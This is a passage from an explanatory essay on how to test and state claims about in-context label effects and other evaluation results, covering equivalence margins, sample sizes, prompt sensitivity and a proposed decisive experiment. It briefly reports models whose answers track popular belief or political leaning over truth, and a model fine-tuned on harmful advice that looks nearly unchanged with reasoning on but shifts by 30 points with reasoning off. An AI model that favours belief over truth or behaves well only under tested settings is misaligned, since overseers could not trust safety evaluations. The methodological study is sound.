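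They also had trouble reproducing the coherence method. On the task of comparing replies, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Using over ten times as many training examples improved accuracy by about 10 points with gold labels, but the simpler methods, which rely on unchecked labels, improved less and usually not at all.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why coherent labels can work. It treats the trained model as the best available prior and coherence as a way to avoid overfitting to a few labels. But if people consistently make the same mistake in the model's training text, a set of labels with that mistake could also be coherent.

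Suppose truth and popular belief agree on 12 of 16 demonstrations and disagree on four. A labeller who always follows popular belief gets 75% of the labels right. If the model's assumed error rate for labels is 10%, the four disagreements favour popular belief over truth as the intended concept by 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. Suppose another labeller also makes four errors, but only one is on a disagreement. These labels favour truth by 9², or 81 to 1. Both sets use the words "true" and "false" and are 75% correct, so a model can infer which concept is meant only from which label is paired with which statement.

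In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested cases where a model could base its answers on a feature other than truth. Mentioning in the prompt a character who agreed with one of two mathematical solutions lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method, including prompts with random labels, gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. On a task that people can't judge, researchers would have no correct labels with which to detect this failure.

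## How to test and state such a claim so that it holds

Alignment researchers often claim that some flaw makes little difference, for instance that unchecked labels are good enough or that fine-tuning leaves a model's safety intact. "Labels barely matter" is the same kind of claim. It was roughly true of the experiment behind it but misled people about other models, tasks and prompts. Some standard practices in statistics and experimental design would have prevented much of the dispute.

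### Stating the claim

The table compares the wording of Min and colleagues' abstract with what they tested.

| | Abstract | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the labels | Random replacement | Labels drawn evenly from the task's own set, so some stay correct |
| Models | 12, including GPT-3 | Six, each run with two methods, the two largest on only six datasets |
| Tasks | "a range of" classification and multiple-choice tasks | 26 established datasets with fixed answers |
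| Demonstrations | Number not given | 16, chosen at random |
| Measure | "performance" | Macro-F1 or accuracy, averaged over datasets |
| Loss | "barely hurts" | 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice on average, nearly 14 at worst |

A claim that states these limits is still short enough for an abstract: "With 16 randomly chosen demonstrations, random labels lowered the macro-F1 of six language models on familiar classification tasks by 2.6 points on average and by nearly 14 points in the worst case."

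Later results are easier to compare with this scoped claim than with the headline. Kossen and colleagues used up to 140 demonstrations and measured log likelihood, so the larger effects they found extend the scoped claim and contradict only the headline. Yoo and colleagues' results for GPT-J conflict more directly with the scoped claim, because their set-up was much closer to the original one.

### Deciding how small is small enough

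"Barely hurts" is a claim of equivalence: it says that two conditions give nearly the same result. Researchers often support such claims by reporting that a difference was not statistically significant. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that this can happen either because there is no meaningful difference or because the experiment was too small or too noisy to detect one.

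An equivalence test needs a margin, the largest difference the researcher would treat as negligible. The usual method, set out for psychologists in *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), tests whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. The data do so at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. For labels, only the interval's upper limit for the loss matters, because it would not be a problem if random labels improved performance. Statisticians call this one-sided version a non-inferiority test.

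Suppose three experiments all measure a loss of 2.6 points but differ in precision.

| Standard error | 90% interval for the loss | Significant loss? | Shown to be under 5 points? | Shown to be under 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.3 to 2.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1.0 | 1.0 to 4.2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3.0 | −2.3 to 7.5 | No | No | No |

In the second experiment, labels reliably affect the score, and random labels also barely hurt if the margin is 5 points. Both sides of the dispute could therefore be right about the same data. The third experiment found no significant loss, but it can't rule out a loss of 7 points.

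Min and colleagues set no margin, which is still common. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed model, one made smaller or changed to need less computation, is as good as the original. None of the claims had a numerical margin set in advance.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends setting the margin before seeing the data and basing it on something practical. For labels, that could be the loss at which paying annotators becomes worthwhile. The margin should also be smaller than the effect in dispute. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) used a margin of 5 points, although a rival explanation predicted an effect of 5 points or more. The paper acknowledges that passing the test therefore did not rule out that explanation.

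Researchers who haven't set a margin can still report the largest loss consistent with their data. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this to avoid choosing a threshold. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) points out that a bound calculated afterwards only excludes larger effects and doesn't establish equivalence. In the second experiment above, the researchers could write that they had ruled out losses above 4.2 points, and readers could judge whether 4.2 points is small.

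### How many test items are enough

If a model answers 80% of 100 test items correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04,

or 4 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 88%. With 100 items per dataset, as in Wei and colleagues' experiments, a single dataset therefore can't show a loss of 2.6 points. If the two conditions used separate sets of 100 items, the standard error of the difference would be 5.7 points, and the experiment would detect such a loss only about 7% of the time.

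Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of items needed. For a 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists), it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²,

where δ is the loss to detect and v is the variance of the difference for one item. With separate sets of items and accuracy near 80%, v is about 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. A loss of 2.6 points then requires about 3,700 items per condition. The formula is for accuracy. For macro-F1, researchers would have to estimate the precision by resampling their data.

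Testing the same items in both conditions usually reduces this number. Items the model gets right both times or wrong both times contribute nothing to the difference, so v is roughly the share of items whose correctness changes.

| Items whose correctness changes | Items needed to detect a 2.6-point loss |
|---|---|
| 5% | 580 |
| 12% | 1,390 |
| 20% | 2,320 |
| 32% | 3,720 |

Pairing brings no benefit at 32%, because two unrelated sets of answers with 80% accuracy would differ that often by chance. Finding the right row for random labels requires a pilot study. The 12% is the median Singh found in 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals. In 145 of these comparisons, the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of the 145 they got different items right, so the share of changed answers is worth reporting alongside the loss.

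Proving that a loss is small can take far more data than detecting it. Suppose that random labels lower accuracy by 2.6 points and change whether the model answers correctly on 12% of items. Showing with 80% power that the loss is under 5 points takes about 1,300 paired items. Showing that it is under 3 points takes about 46,000, because the true loss is only 0.4 points below that limit.

Pairing also requires records that link each item's results across conditions. *The Deterministic Horizon* kept the result for every item but not these links, so it couldn't run a paired test on 5,000 items it had collected.

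If a model samples its answers, the same prompt can also give different results. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that, in a test of refusals, a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B disagreed with the majority of 20 answers on about 7.5% of prompts. Averaging several answers per question helps up to a point. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number reduces it by more than two thirds. Using the model's probabilities instead of sampled answers removes the noise from sampling.

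### Sampling prompts and tasks

More test items don't help if they all share the same unusual prompt. Miller shows how much such grouping can matter using DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. The standard error was 0.44 when calculated as if the questions were independent and 1.34 when calculated to allow for shared passages.

Test items that share a set of demonstrations form a similar group. Suppose researchers draw five sets of demonstrations and test 100 items with each. If results within a set have a correlation of 0.05, the 500 results are worth only

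500 / (1 + 99 × 0.05) ≈ 84

independent ones. Pan and colleagues avoided this by drawing new demonstrations for every test item. A study should also test some items with many different draws, since otherwise it can't tell a moderate loss in every prompt from a complete reversal in a few.

The wording of the prompt also affects results. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compared four ways of making a model imitate participants in psychology studies. For DeepSeek V3.2 on one study, the four designs differed by up to 24.4 points, and three wordings of the same design differed by up to 13.3. For Mistral Nemo on another study, the designs differed by up to 3.2 points and the wordings by up to 2.4, so the choice of wording could easily have changed the ranking of the designs.

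A representative wording is hard to pick by eye. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that, in prompts asking models to grade answers, features such as length, syntax and the role given to the model predicted agreement between models no better than chance. Sampling several wordings is safer, as *The LALA Benchmark* (2026) did with up to ten versions of each of 222 questions about language and literature.

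Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that rigid scoring rules miss correct answers in unexpected forms, and finds much less variation between prompts when another model judges the answers. Singh found that a different rule for extracting answers raised one model's accuracy on GSM8K from 23.2% to 56.6% without changing any of its output. Researchers should check the scoring before they attribute a difference to the prompt. Even with better scoring, they still need to test rewordings, because *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) finds that many errors on multiple-choice tests come from how the options are phrased, even for frontier models.

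Results vary most between tasks. The seven losses listed earlier for GPT-J, from 0.3 to 50.7 points, have a standard deviation of 19 points. If all 17 datasets vary that much, the standard error of their mean is 19/√17, or 4.6 points, no matter how many items each dataset has. The true figure may be lower, because those seven were chosen to show the range. GPT-J's mean loss of 17.7 points would still be clearly above zero, but a mean loss of 2.6 would not. An average over a few datasets is a poor guide to the result on a new one.

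Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Similar Is Not Useful* how testing too few tasks can mislead. While studying how to choose demonstrations for a robot controller, they reached six conclusions that looked well supported but that they withdrew after more measurement. One was a steady trend with the number of demonstrations, which appeared across three tasks but disappeared across seven. Another rested on a correlation of 0.999, which fell to 0.925 and then 0.837 as they added tasks. They also concluded from a single draw that a simple search method failed, but over repeated draws it averaged 73.8% success, compared with 65.7% for choosing similar demonstrations. Min and colleagues' limited results for GPT-3 could easily contain patterns that would also disappear with more measurement.

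### Checking the experiment itself

Even a precise experiment can lack construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what researchers intend it to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks for construct validity and turned the results into a checklist. In label experiments, a fall in accuracy measures the effect of the input-label pairing only if the label frequencies stay the same. A quick test on invented answers would also have exposed the override rate that could only be zero.

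Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, adapts two further checks from laboratory science to safety testing. The first is a null test, which measures the same model twice. On questions about whether a model would seek more resources or power than its task needs, the two samples of answers typically differed by about 3 points. The second check introduces an effect of known strength to see whether the test detects it. Kaplan did this by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice in which a chosen share of the answers was subtly harmful.

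Both checks would work for labels. The null test would compare two independent draws of correctly labelled demonstrations. For the known effect, researchers could mislabel the demonstrations in a task like the private Slack messages, where a model can succeed only by using the labels. An experiment that finds no loss in performance on that task is unlikely to detect one on any other.

Kaplan's results also show why a claim needs a stated scope even when the statistics are good. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of acceptable answers, compared with a model trained only on correct advice.

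| Harmful share of training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the 95% interval for the 75% model runs from −3.2 to +1.4, so the model would pass an equivalence test with a 5-point margin. But the same weights produced a 30-point change when Kaplan switched reasoning off. Anyone who reported only the first result, without naming the setting, would have called a badly altered model safe.

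Kaplan also put 100 exchanges containing medical advice into the prompt instead of training on them. With reasoning on, harmful exchanges caused little or no detectable change compared with correct ones. The test could reliably detect a change of 2.5 points on the questions about seeking resources, but a change in compliance with harmful requests had to reach 11.1 points to be reliably detected. The result is therefore reassuring about resource seeking but much less so about compliance, where smaller changes could have been missed.

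### Two results that depended on the model or the material

A training experiment closely resembles the label dispute. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) assigned rewards at random instead. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, still gained 21.4 points on the MATH-500 problems, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards. Three of the researchers, including Sewon Min, had also worked on the 2022 label study.

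This time they tested the limits of the finding and reported those limits in the abstract. Across ten models, misleading rewards often improved Qwen models but rarely improved Llama or OLMo models, and sometimes made those models worse. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B did clearly better with correct rewards on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held after the models' training data ended. Shao and colleagues warn that researchers who test new training methods only on Qwen models may mistake such gains for real progress.

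Their explanation also involves a prior. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code, and its answers were right 60.9% of the time when it did and 28.0% when it didn't. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%, even with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes rival explanations, including that the model had seen the test. Given 60% of each problem, Qwen could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, while Llama 3.1 8B managed 3.8%. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) argues that random rewards can help even when the model hasn't seen the test. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave identical answers and identical random rewards to two training stages of one OLMo-2 model and got different outcomes, so the result also depends on the model being trained.

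The choice of baseline matters here too. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that papers claiming better reasoning from such training should at least show that the trained models beat few-shot prompting, which requires no training. Comparing demonstrations with a zero-shot prompt that doesn't list the permitted answers also sets too weak a baseline.

The second case concerns the test material. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, people judge which of three lines matches another after hearing everyone else in the room give the same wrong answer. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) repeated the experiment on language models with scripted participants. Llama 3.3 70B followed the majority in 46.2% of trials when the prompt named the experiment and described the model as agreeable. When Bose replaced the lines with strings of invented symbols, the figure fell to 3.8%.

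With 120 trials in each condition, that drop is far too large to be due to chance. It suggests that Llama was largely reproducing a famous study. But gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, fell only from 96.7% to 85.8%, so the explanation doesn't apply to every model. When the prompt neither named the experiment nor described a personality, all three models that Bose tested followed the majority in fewer than 1% of trials. The claim "Llama conforms 46% of the time" would therefore omit three conditions that the result depends on. Bose used only one replacement task, and Llama sometimes made mistakes on it even without companions, so testing more replacement tasks would make the conclusion safer.

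SST-2 is also well known, so models have probably seen many of its reviews with their labels. Label experiments therefore need new texts, just as Bose needed new symbols.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

No published study varies the labels, the strength of the prior, the number of demonstrations and the model together. A study that did so could use 30 tasks, each with two equally common labels and newly written texts. Ten would be familiar tasks such as sentiment classification, ten would use a researcher's own definitions, and ten would have rules that a model can learn only from the labels. To measure the prior, researchers would give each model an instruction that names the permitted labels, without demonstrations, and record the probability it assigns to the correct label.

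The other factors would be:

- Labels: 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% wrong, with equally many errors in each class so that label frequencies don't change, plus a condition with arbitrary labels.
- Number of demonstrations: 8, 16, 64 and 256 in total, chosen at random in the main experiment and by similarity to the test input in a smaller one.
- Models: two open families in at least four sizes, each with and without instruction tuning, and the strongest current models with reasoning on and off. GPT-J, run with both the direct and the channel method on short prompts, would connect the results to the 2022 papers.

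Each task would have 1,400 test items. Every item would get its own demonstrations and one of ten prompt wordings, and only the labels would then change. That makes about a million prompts per model, so the most expensive models might be tested with only 16 and 256 demonstrations. The measures would be accuracy, the share of changed answers and log likelihood. Where a company doesn't reveal its model's probabilities, repeated answers would replace log likelihood. With so many comparisons, some would look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for this across all the comparisons, including those that a researcher might otherwise leave out.

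A 5-point margin would suit this design because, if 12% of items change, 1,400 items are about enough to show that a true loss of 2.6 points is below that margin. The table gives the results each position seems to imply. Ideally, researchers from all sides would agree on these predictions before anyone ran the experiment.

| Test | Labels matter little | Labels matter | Models both recognise and learn tasks |
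|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar task, half the labels wrong | Loss under 5 points for all models and prompt lengths | Loss over 5 points wherever the model can do the task | Loss under 5 points for small models with short prompts, larger for large models with long ones |
| Rule found only in the labels, all correct | Accuracy near guessing | Accuracy above guessing and rising with more demonstrations | Near guessing for small models, well above it for large ones |
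| Familiar task, all labels wrong | The usual answers remain | Answers move towards the flipped rule, but with less confidence than normal even at 256 demonstrations | Large models adopt the flipped rule and small ones don't |

The second test is the hardest for the strict view that labels matter little, because any success would show that the model had learned from the pairing. The first is the hardest for critics of that view, because a loss reliably under 5 points in strong models with 256 demonstrations would confirm the original claim for familiar tasks. Losses that closely followed the measured prior, whatever the model's size, would be evidence against size as the explanation for the disagreement. Large differences between tasks with equally strong priors would be a problem for all three positions, and researchers would have to look for the cause in the tasks themselves.
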